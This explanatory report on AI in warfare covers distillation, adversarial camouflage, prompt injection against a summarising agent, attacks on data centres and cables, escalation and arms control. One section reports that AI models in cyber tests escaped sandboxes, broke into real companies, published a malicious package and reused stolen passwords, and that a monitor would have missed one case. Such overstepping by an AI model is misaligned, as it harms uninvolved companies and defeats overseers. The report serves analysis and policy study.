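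A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without getting the file. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models, and US agencies acknowledged in a September 2026 advisory that the technique is legitimate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. In the same advisory, the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of using it to extract restricted capabilities from American models. The companies had taken billions of tokens from exchanges with these models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

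No patch can stop distillation entirely, because it copies a model using the same answers that customers pay for. A provider can close suspicious accounts and limit the number of questions, but this causes honest customers some inconvenience. For an army whose model answers only its own staff, distillation is a much smaller threat than theft.

### Misleading what the sensors see

Patterns like those on the invented camouflage netting can fool real image models. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. People could still easily recognise the sign, but an image model classified it as a speed limit sign in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car.

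By June 2026, Russian forces in Ukraine were painting vehicles in vivid stripes, possibly to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones, according to Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the model learned from. He thought any one pattern would work only briefly. Ukrainian developers can photograph the striped trucks and add the images to the training data. Russian crews can then switch to different paint.

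In November, Miller reported in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Russian troops were using mannequins as decoys. A dummy may fool a human drone pilot as well as a model, so it is less clearly an attack on AI. Armies have always tried to deceive each other's observers. Maurin recalls in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that his first task in a command post at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call for the Russians listening in. The stripes are unusual because they would make a truck more conspicuous to a person while perhaps hiding it from software.

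The use of the paint is much better documented than its effect. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare the losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and both armies would have reasons to keep the figures secret.

A programmer can't fix this weakness by correcting the image model's code, because the code has no mistake in it. The model learned from a limited set of pictures and performs worse on anything very different. Retraining it on striped trucks may fix its errors on stripes but not on the next pattern. An enemy can also make a model report something that isn't there, which would matter most if it caused a false alarm in a nuclear warning system.

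### Instructions hidden in text

Suppose the headquarters adds an AI agent that reads patrol reports, emails and captured documents every night and drafts a summary for the commander. An enemy could leave behind a document with a sentence that tells the agent to omit a certain village from the summary. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Conventional programs can keep commands apart from data. A well-written database program treats whatever a visitor types into a form as text, even if the visitor types a command. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a captured document as one stream of tokens, with no strict boundary between them, so it may follow commands that an enemy has planted in the document. This attack is called prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore instructions from untrusted text, which makes the attack less likely to work but does not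 rule it out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully preventable.

This attack works on commercial products. In June 2025 the company Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched that route and said no customers had been affected, but the underlying weakness, that the assistant mixes commands with data, remained. Public evidence of this attack in war is also lacking, partly because armies have only recently begun to use such agents.

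### Data centres, satellite links and cables

An enemy who cannot deceive or steal a model may be able to disrupt access to it by attacking the data centres it runs on. After the Iranian strikes of March 2026, Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Amazon site in Bahrain to learn what part such centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn reported that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including some intelligence functions that use Claude. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

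Drone strikes on data centres have exposed a limit of backup arrangements. Cloud providers divide a region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that should not all fail together. Iranian strikes took out two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. A customer who had stored copies in two zones to protect against a fire could have lost both at once. Attackers can also disable a data centre without hitting the servers. Cooling units, generators and gas turbines often stand in the open, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that destroying some of the cooling units can take a whole site offline.

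A lost connection can stop military operations even when the machines at both ends still work, as happened in Ukraine in October 2026. Ukrainian units use Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, to connect vehicles and drones on the move. Overnight on 13 October, a new limit on how fast a terminal could move while staying connected forced troops to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. A defence ministry source said the service was restored within two days, but the minister did not announce full use until 24 October, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*.

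The cause of the cut in Starlink service to Ukraine's military remained unclear. It came during a crisis between President Trump and President Zelensky, and Washington did not confirm that it had imposed any restrictions, according to Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes* (2026). A company or government that controls a drone's connection can disrupt the drone without hacking it, by changing the terms of service. Ukraine's software engineers could not have removed this dependence with a patch.

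Most data between continents travels through cables on the seabed. In *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, Nikolich and Gallo (2026) put the number of cable faults at 150 to 200 a year, mostly from fishing gear, anchors and other accidents. About 22 ships can repair them, which makes seven to nine repairs per ship per year. This works well as long as faults come one at a time and operators can reroute traffic. In February 2023, Vietnam had damage to five international cables within a short period, and restoring full service took nine months. An attacker therefore only has to cut cables faster than the ships can repair them. China could also withhold repair ships, because the Chinese state controls one of the three operators that repair cables in the Pacific.

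Russia has rehearsed an attack on undersea cables, according to two Western officials cited in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), a Reuters story. In spring 2026, Russian submersibles simulated using a weapon against cables near Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. Two cables link Svalbard to the mainland and carry the data from the world's largest satellite ground station. British, Norwegian and American forces confronted the vessels, which left without damaging anything. The Kremlin denies conducting sabotage in NATO countries.

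The maritime analytics company Windward counted at least 11 cables damaged or cut in the Baltic Sea between October 2023 and the end of 2025, but its count does not separate sabotage from careless anchoring. The harm a cut cable would do to military AI is also hard to estimate, because software that analyses satellite pictures is useless if the pictures do not arrive, while a drone that carries its own model would hardly be affected.

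### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence for the headquarters is to keep checking the image model's work. Suppose the analysts can examine 300 photographs a day and pick 100 of them at random from the bottom of the queue. If snow has made the model miss vehicles in 1 percent of the photographs at the bottom, the analysts have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one on the first day (1 − 0.99^100). If a backdoor hides vehicles in only 0.1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. Random checks therefore catch a general failure quickly but a selective one slowly, and they take a third of the analysts' time.

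To guard against poisoning, the contractor can record where each picture came from, have two people label the important ones and look for suspicious groups of pictures before training. These checks add labour costs and delay every update. When the enemy repaints its trucks every few weeks, the army has to choose between a thoroughly checked model and one that recognises the trucks in their current paint.

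Adding a second kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera, helps against camouflage because paint does not hide an engine's heat. However, the camera makes each drone heavier and more expensive, and the enemy may respond with heated decoys. The most dependable way to protect the agent that drafts summaries is to let it read captured documents but not send messages, delete files or change the photo queue. The staff then have to do those jobs themselves, which makes the agent less useful. A hidden instruction could also still distort the summary, so somebody would have to compare it with some of the original reports.

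An army can keep a working copy of its AI model on a brigade's own machines in case it loses its cloud service or cable connection, for example after a drone strike on a distant data centre. But this makes the model easier to steal, because the enemy can capture copies near the front. The army also has to buy and power hardware that sits idle most of the time, and update each copy separately. An open-weight model makes local copies easy to set up, and a smaller model may run on a single computer. Attestation, a signed report from a device on what it is running, could help the army detect a copy that someone had altered.

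## How could an AI-related cyber incident escalate into war?

A government that finds an intruder in a military network must judge what the intruder wants and who sent it, often before it has good evidence. If it judges wrongly, it may move forces or retaliate, and its rival then has to interpret that response. No cyber incident is known to have started a war, so the mechanisms below are based more on reasoning than on experience.

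### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Suppose a rival state fears that a brigade is about to cross the border. It breaks into the headquarters' network to read the brigade's plans, maps the network to find where they are stored, and installs a hidden program so that it can return. An army that wanted to disable the headquarters would take the same steps and then add a payload, which an intruder with access can send in seconds. When the brigade's staff find the hidden program, they cannot tell whether it is for spying or sabotage, so they disconnect the server, move the drones and ask for reinforcements. The rival loses access to the plans just as the brigade starts to move, which seems to confirm its fear.

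The political scientist Ben Buchanan described this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). Sometimes the choice of target suggests whether an intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage. In February 2024, US agencies judged that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had entered American energy, water and transport networks to prepare for sabotage in a future crisis, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denied involvement. The choice of the headquarters as a target gives no such clue, because an enemy would want both to read its files and to shut it down.

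As AI makes intrusions easier to carry out, there will probably be more of them to misread. Better detection can also mislead. A state that finds several hidden programs during a border crisis could mistake them for new attacks, even if some had been in place for years.

### Less time to decide

An AI agent can move through a network faster than a human team can meet to discuss it, which tempts defenders to let software respond. Suppose two rivals both have software that can disable a foreign server without human approval. One side's program misclassifies a faulty update as an attack and disables the server that sent it. The other side's program classifies this as an attack and responds, and commanders learn of the exchange after several rounds. Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push a leading US share index down about 9 percent before it recovered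 most of the loss, in well under an hour. Stock exchanges later cancelled some of the trades, but there would be no such remedy if a cyber incident led to a missile strike.

For most networks, however, the pressure to respond quickly is partly self-imposed. A ministry that loses its email can restore it first and decide on retaliation a month later. The pressure is real when the network controls something an enemy could destroy in the meantime, such as air defences.

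### Uncertain attribution

Investigators identify attackers partly by their habits, such as the tools they reuse, the hours they work and the language mistakes they make. AI agents make these clues less reliable, because two groups that run the same open-weight model may issue similar commands, at any hour and without spelling mistakes. Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code resembling that of a North Korean group, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

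A mistake would be especially dangerous if a third party wanted two nuclear-armed states to fight. Strategists call a nuclear war provoked this way a catalytic nuclear war. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, connected this old problem with AI. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda drops the assumption that the third party must be human. He imagines AI agents that are hard to shut down because they earn the money for their own computing power. While pursuing some unrelated goal, such an agent might probe a sensitive network or forge messages between two governments. A frightened government that detected this might conclude that its adversary controlled the agent.

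Panda presents this as a theoretical possibility, and several of the scenarios require agents with unusual goals and a lot of freedom. Uncertainty about the culprit can also restrain a government, since bombing the wrong country would be a serious mistake. This uncertainty becomes more dangerous when the government already has a suspect and feels that it cannot wait.

### Networks that serve conventional and nuclear forces

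Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) write in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that newer NC3 systems may share more of their networks with conventional forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, called this mixing "entanglement" in a 2018 article on its escalation risks.

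American early-warning satellites can detect both nuclear-armed missiles and shorter-range conventional ones. An enemy in a conventional war might disrupt the satellites' ground stations to help its conventional missiles get past American defences. US commanders would see their nuclear warning system failing in the middle of a war, and might suspect that a nuclear strike was next. They could raise the alert level or disperse bombers, and the enemy might read those steps as preparation for an American first strike. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command or warning systems as one possible reason for Washington to consider using nuclear weapons.

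AI adds to this risk in at least two ways. An intruder might feed false data to AI software that analyses warning signals, which Wehsener and colleagues fear could confuse leaders and strengthen a "use them or lose them" attitude. AI could also help conventional forces find mobile nuclear launchers, as Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. A state that fears losing its launchers this way has more reason to panic if it finds an intruder in the network that records their positions. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions do not remove this danger, because a human could still misread the intrusion.

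Isolating a network from the internet helps protect it, but the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges on an isolated network. Still, Wehsener and colleagues found that earlier studies had mostly assumed that attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would cause escalation, without working out how, or by how much.

### Why tampering makes true warnings less credible

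Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. The real figures are secret, but as a made-up example, suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. About 10 of every 11 alarms would then be false.

Over 10 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real.

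Suppose technicians find signs of tampering in the software, and officers conclude that false alarms may occur on 1 day in 1,000. Over the same period they would expect about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of 10,099 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be real. Even if the intruder never triggered a false alarm, the officers' suspicion is enough to change how much weight they should give the next alarm.

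An officer who ignored every alarm would then be right 99 percent of the time and would also ignore a real attack. An enemy planning an attack could exploit this by leaving obvious traces of tampering beforehand. But in a crisis, leaders would also think an attack more likely, which changes the result considerably:

| Chance of attack on a given day | Alarms that are real, with false alarms on 1 day in 10,000 | Alarms that are real, with false alarms on 1 day in 1,000 |
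|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

The bottom right-hand figure is probably the most worrying. If an alarm has a 1 percent chance of being real, leaders can safely treat it as a probable fault and keep checking. At 50 percent, they might have to risk either ignoring a real attack or responding to a false alarm. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and officers spend part of that time checking the alarm.

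The usual remedy is a second, independent sensor, such as a radar that can confirm what a satellite reports. With the original calm-day figures and a radar as accurate as the satellite, an alarm from both would be real 99.9 percent of the time. If both had the higher false-alarm rate, the figure would still be 91 percent. Both figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. If one intruder could have reached both, perhaps through shared software, the second alarm adds much less confidence.

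People also use evidence that this calculation leaves out. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. The system had misidentified reflected sunlight as launches. An intruder who knew that officers reason this way could fake a larger attack.

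### AI models that broke into real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of intrusions that nobody had ordered. OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. Two of its models had used a zero-day vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment, then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

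Anthropic then searched its own records, and Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. These involved exercises by the testing company Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. A misconfiguration gave the test machines internet access they should not have had.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Claude did with this access. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library for Python programmers. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to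 a security company, and Claude used passwords stolen from it to gain further access. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it realised the target was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and at first it considered the incidents mainly operational failures. It later concluded that the models had discounted inconvenient evidence and acted recklessly. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the target was part of the exercise. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt by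 the models to hide their actions and no goals beyond the assigned task.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two, then stopped when it identified the companies as real. Meta confirmed an incident of its own in August. One of its models had exploited a vulnerability after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*.

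### How would a state have read these intrusions?

The companies have not reported any military victims. But if a computer at a Chinese missile manufacturer had installed Mythos 5's package, investigators would have found a program that stole passwords and sent them to an outside collection point, followed by logins with those passwords. If they had traced the activity to an American AI company with government customers, they would probably have concluded that the United States was spying on them.

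They might also have noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its first three incidents had not detected the intrusions. A defence ministry that did notice could compare the intrusion with other suspected espionage cases, so when tensions were low it would probably repair its systems and perhaps make a diplomatic protest.

The Hugging Face case suggests how long it might take to identify the source of an attack. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Many experts assumed that a foreign government was testing the company's defences, Bailey (2026) writes in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*. At least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI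 realising that its own models were responsible, according to Saunders' *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, which draws on Reuters. By then, Hugging Face had already called the FBI.

A crisis can unfold in less than a week. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, for example, lasted four days. If an American AI model had entered one side's air-defence network that week, the fighting could have ended before anyone in the United States knew about the intrusion.

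Even a quick explanation might not convince the victim, because a spy agency that was caught could also claim that a test had gone wrong. The company could hand over the model's records, but the victim might suspect the company of editing them. Genuine records can also mislead. Anthropic found that some of its new monitoring software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning would have led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

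### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of nuclear-armed states. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, in seven scenarios with different stakes, and some games had a deadline.

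At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game, but all-out nuclear attacks on cities were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in to the opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive as a deadline approached, which suggests that time pressure can affect AI advisers as well as people.

A small game with no real casualties is weak evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The list of actions included nuclear strikes every turn, and the models may have treated the exercise as a contest to win. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Only one country in that game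 had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game immediately, so the rules rewarded a choice that might be suicidal in reality.

An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues also tested people for comparison. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of such experts. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed considerably with details of the scenario. But these models were much older than today's.

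No government has put a model in charge of a war, so how people use a model's advice matters more. In a 2023 table-top exercise by Wehsener and colleagues, players trusted human advisers more than AI, but people may have become less cautious since. According to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, to prepare a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The report was wrong. It circulated across the US military, which started planning to intercept the ship, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

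The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relies on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The incident involved no hacking, and boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war. But the case makes it more plausible that an enemy who poisoned an intelligence system could get a false report past several layers of human review.

### Why cyber incidents have rarely escalated

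States have been breaking into each other's networks for decades, and the states that were hacked have almost always responded with more spying, sanctions, criminal charges or nothing. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it also launched a cyberattack on the satellite internet company Viasat. The attack cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member, but NATO did not treat it as an armed attack. In a rare exception in May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire.

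Cyber operations can also give leaders an alternative to force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. Stuxnet delayed part of Iran's nuclear programme without bombs. These operations often cause temporary damage that both sides can play down, which makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate.

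Experiments provide some evidence of this restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack with the same effects. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a war game with 580 players. Some teams learned that their nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, but this gave them no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that had a way into the enemy's system, because they became overconfident, which encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Teams with a vulnerability tended to delegate or automate launch authority.

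The historical record is reassuring about ordinary peacetime intrusions, but it cannot rule out a small risk of war from each one. If 1,000 comparable intrusions had caused no war, the risk could still be as high as 0.3 percent per intrusion, because at that rate there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no war in 1,000 intrusions. Another 10,000 intrusions at the same rate would be expected to cause about 30 wars. The real risk is surely much lower for most intrusions, since states do not go to war over stolen emails. It could be much higher for an intrusion into a nuclear warning system during a crisis, but too few such cases are known to estimate it.

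## Why is software hard to bring under arms control?

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every missile had an identification number, and each side told the other when it moved one. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice up to 18 times a year, choose a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors learned their number but not their design. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026, but both sides could still count missiles.

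The checks used to verify the INF Treaty of 1987 work on objects that are hard to hide and change little from month to month, which is seldom true of software. The treaty abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 of them under each other's supervision. The checks included data exchanges, inspections at missile bases and permanent inspection posts at factories. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) report in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* that researchers value these checks because they were practical and respected both sides' security.

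### Properties that defeat counting

Anyone can copy a program in seconds at almost no cost. Destroying a missile leaves an army with one fewer, but an army that deletes an AI model in front of an inspector may still have a copy on a memory stick. A limit on the number of copies would also mean little, because an army with one copy could make a thousand the same day. Running a thousand copies at once is harder because they all need chips and electricity, and some proposals for AI arms control start from this constraint.

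Civilian and military programs often share the same code. A bank would pay for the skills GPT-6.2 Astra used to break into AISI's test network, to check its own defences. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was doing this kind of check. Governments also have not agreed on what a cyber weapon is. Some proposed definitions depend on the target, the purpose and the intended damage, but Reinhold and Reuter point out that a government can apply these only after an attack. They favour a definition based on technical properties of the software that an inspector could measure.

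Measurable limits of this kind would probably work better for conventional malware than for AI. An inspector could check whether a piece of malware spreads by itself or carries a payload that overwrites disks, but a general-purpose model has no payload until somebody asks it to write one. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) describe a strong trend towards combining cyber weapons with AI, so a definition that covers only fixed malware may not be useful for long.

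Dual use alone does not rule out arms control, since almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely militaries and businesses use the technology. A plant that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that makes bomb material, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of the military. Warships are part of a much larger industry, but an observer can recognise one from outside the shipyard.

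Cyber weapons are hard to recognise and connected to nearly everything. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and also place drones, biotechnology, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970 there. They expect military AI to join these five technologies, of which only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no inspection system.

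Five technologies are a small sample, and the lack of a treaty on motor vehicles may just mean that few governments wanted one. Vaynman and Volpe's history of long-range missiles is more persuasive. American proposals to freeze missile numbers failed in the 1960s partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and for space flight. By the early 1970s, its missiles stood in underground silos and its spacecraft took off from well-known sites elsewhere. American analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the same change to better spy satellites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a technology can become easier to control when armies deploy it in a way that looks different from civilian use. AI has no obvious equivalent of the silo, except perhaps a separate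 military data centre.

A program's abilities can also change overnight. Lamberth and Scharre pointed out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that if only software separates a permitted weapon from a banned one, a state can pass an inspection and install the banned version after the inspectors leave. For example, a software update could let an armed drone that had needed a soldier's approval for every strike choose its own targets, without changing how the drone looks.

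Lamberth and Scharre mention two possible remedies. A device on the drone could report every software change to the inspectors, but armies improve their software when they expect a fight, so a harmless update just before a war could look like a violation. Alternatively, the manufacturer could store the permitted code on a chip that nobody can rewrite. The army could then no longer patch that code, so anyone who found a flaw in it could keep exploiting it.

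Many treaties begin with an exchange of data, which is a problem for zero-day exploits. The United States could tell Russia where its missiles were and still have the missiles afterwards, but if it handed over a list of its exploits, Russia would fix the flaws they depend on. Reinhold and Reuter call a zero-day exploit a "one-shot weapon" because using it also reveals the flaw. States therefore keep their exploits secret, which makes them hard to bargain over.

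An exploit can remain useful after it is disclosed, because many organisations patch slowly, as the victims of WannaCry did. A state could also declare that it has an AI model that finds exploits, and the model would remain useful because it could look for another flaw after each repair. But this would reveal only a general ability, and a rival still could not tell how many exploits the state had stored.

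Finally, private companies own much of the technology. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount for the Carnegie Endowment that in April 2026 a company, not a state, decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Governments would sign an AI treaty, but companies would have to keep the records, admit the inspectors and turn away customers. The chemical industry is private too, and it accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention after pressing for rules to protect its trade secrets. AI developers have more to lose from a careless or dishonest inspector, because they could lose their lead if a single file were stolen.

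*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023), based on expert interviews, also covers most of these obstacles. In its summary of Pleil's related research, the business school ESMT Berlin (2024) adds a lack of political will, which technical improvements cannot fix.

### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could always prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but refuses because the inspectors would also learn things that could help its rival in a war. They therefore consider the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, incomplete. An agreement that needs inspections is possible only if the inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

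Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a stark example of how weapons inspections can seem to threaten a government's survival. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also organised Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. On captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

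As an invented example, suppose an agreement is worth 10 points to each of two states, mostly in money saved. A state that cheats without getting caught gains another 15 points, while a state that gets caught loses the agreement's 10 points. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, a state expects to lose by cheating when 15 × (1 − *p*) is less than 10 × *p*, so *p* must be above 60 percent. The inspected state also has to worry about what else the inspectors learn. If the inspecting state could gain more than 10 points by using that information in an attack or an arms race, it would do better to break the agreement.

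One agreement could limit the number of warheads on each missile, while another could allow targeting models that recognise vehicles but ban models that pick out people.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of the other secrets revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile: satellite pictures only | 45% | 0 points |
| Missile: count covered warheads | 80% | 3 points |
| Missile: take it apart | 95% | 25 points |
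| Targeting model: watch the drones fly | 5% | 0 points |
| Targeting model: test it on the inspectors' pictures | 30% | 12 points |
| Targeting model: examine all code, parameters and training data | 70% | 40 points |

Only the count of covered warheads meets both conditions. Inspectors can count warheads under covers, so the host can hide the design without hiding a violation. The targeting model's file contains both the evidence and the secret. Inspectors who test the model on hundreds of pictures will learn whether it recognises people, but also which camouflage hides a truck from it. They may still miss the violation, because the army can give them a compliant copy and hide the other. A full examination of every known copy would be more likely to detect cheating, but it would also show inspectors how to fool the model and perhaps other systems the army built from the same data.

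The result depends on the numbers. If a cryptographic check could confirm the answer while cutting the 40 points in the last row to 8, the second agreement would become possible too. But if undetected cheating were worth 60 points instead of 15, which is how much some people expect a lead in AI to be worth, the chance of catching it would have to exceed 86 percent, and even counting warheads would no longer be enough.

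Better inspections have saved an agreement before. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected them, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept them either. The final treaty had less sweeping inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Each side knew the other might hide a few violations but judged the risk acceptable.

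Coe and Vaynman also studied the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, but limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors partly because they would have discovered how few supplies it had. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three cases account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. However, other explanations, such as plain distrust, fit many of the same events.

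Their model is probably too optimistic for software in assuming that monitors may miss a violation but never report one that did not happen. Software monitors would have to deal with thousands of innocent updates. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that better AI helps inspectors to spy as well as to check. A state that hands over harmless-looking records of its chip use today has to consider what its rival's AI might work out from them in five years. If it hands over less, its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access.

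### Which limits have held?

Lamberth and Scharre studied more than a century of arms control to see why some limits held and others collapsed. A weapon's usefulness mattered at least as much as its cruelty. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but the states that own them have kept them for their unique political value. Most states have given up gas, which is less useful to them.

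Complete bans held better in wartime than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. For example, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. Agreements also held better when few countries had to join and each could check on the others. Whether they were legally binding made little difference. States kept to them mainly for fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars, in which one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other.

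Rules about new technology have often failed because governments guessed wrong about how it would develop. Before the First World War, they banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by prohibiting lasers specifically designed to blind people, whatever their power or construction.

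The lessons are useful, but some of the successes were easy and others incomplete. Blinding lasers were easy to ban because few armies seem to have badly wanted them. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on biological weapons as a success, although the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after joining the convention.

Their findings also conflict somewhat with their advice on AI. Complete bans did best, but they think a complete ban on military AI would be as impractical as a ban on all industrial technology in the 19th century. They therefore recommend limits on particular applications, even though restrictions on how armies used aircraft and submarines were among the least successful in their historical account. The laser ban suggests a compromise in which a rule covers a narrow field without exceptions.

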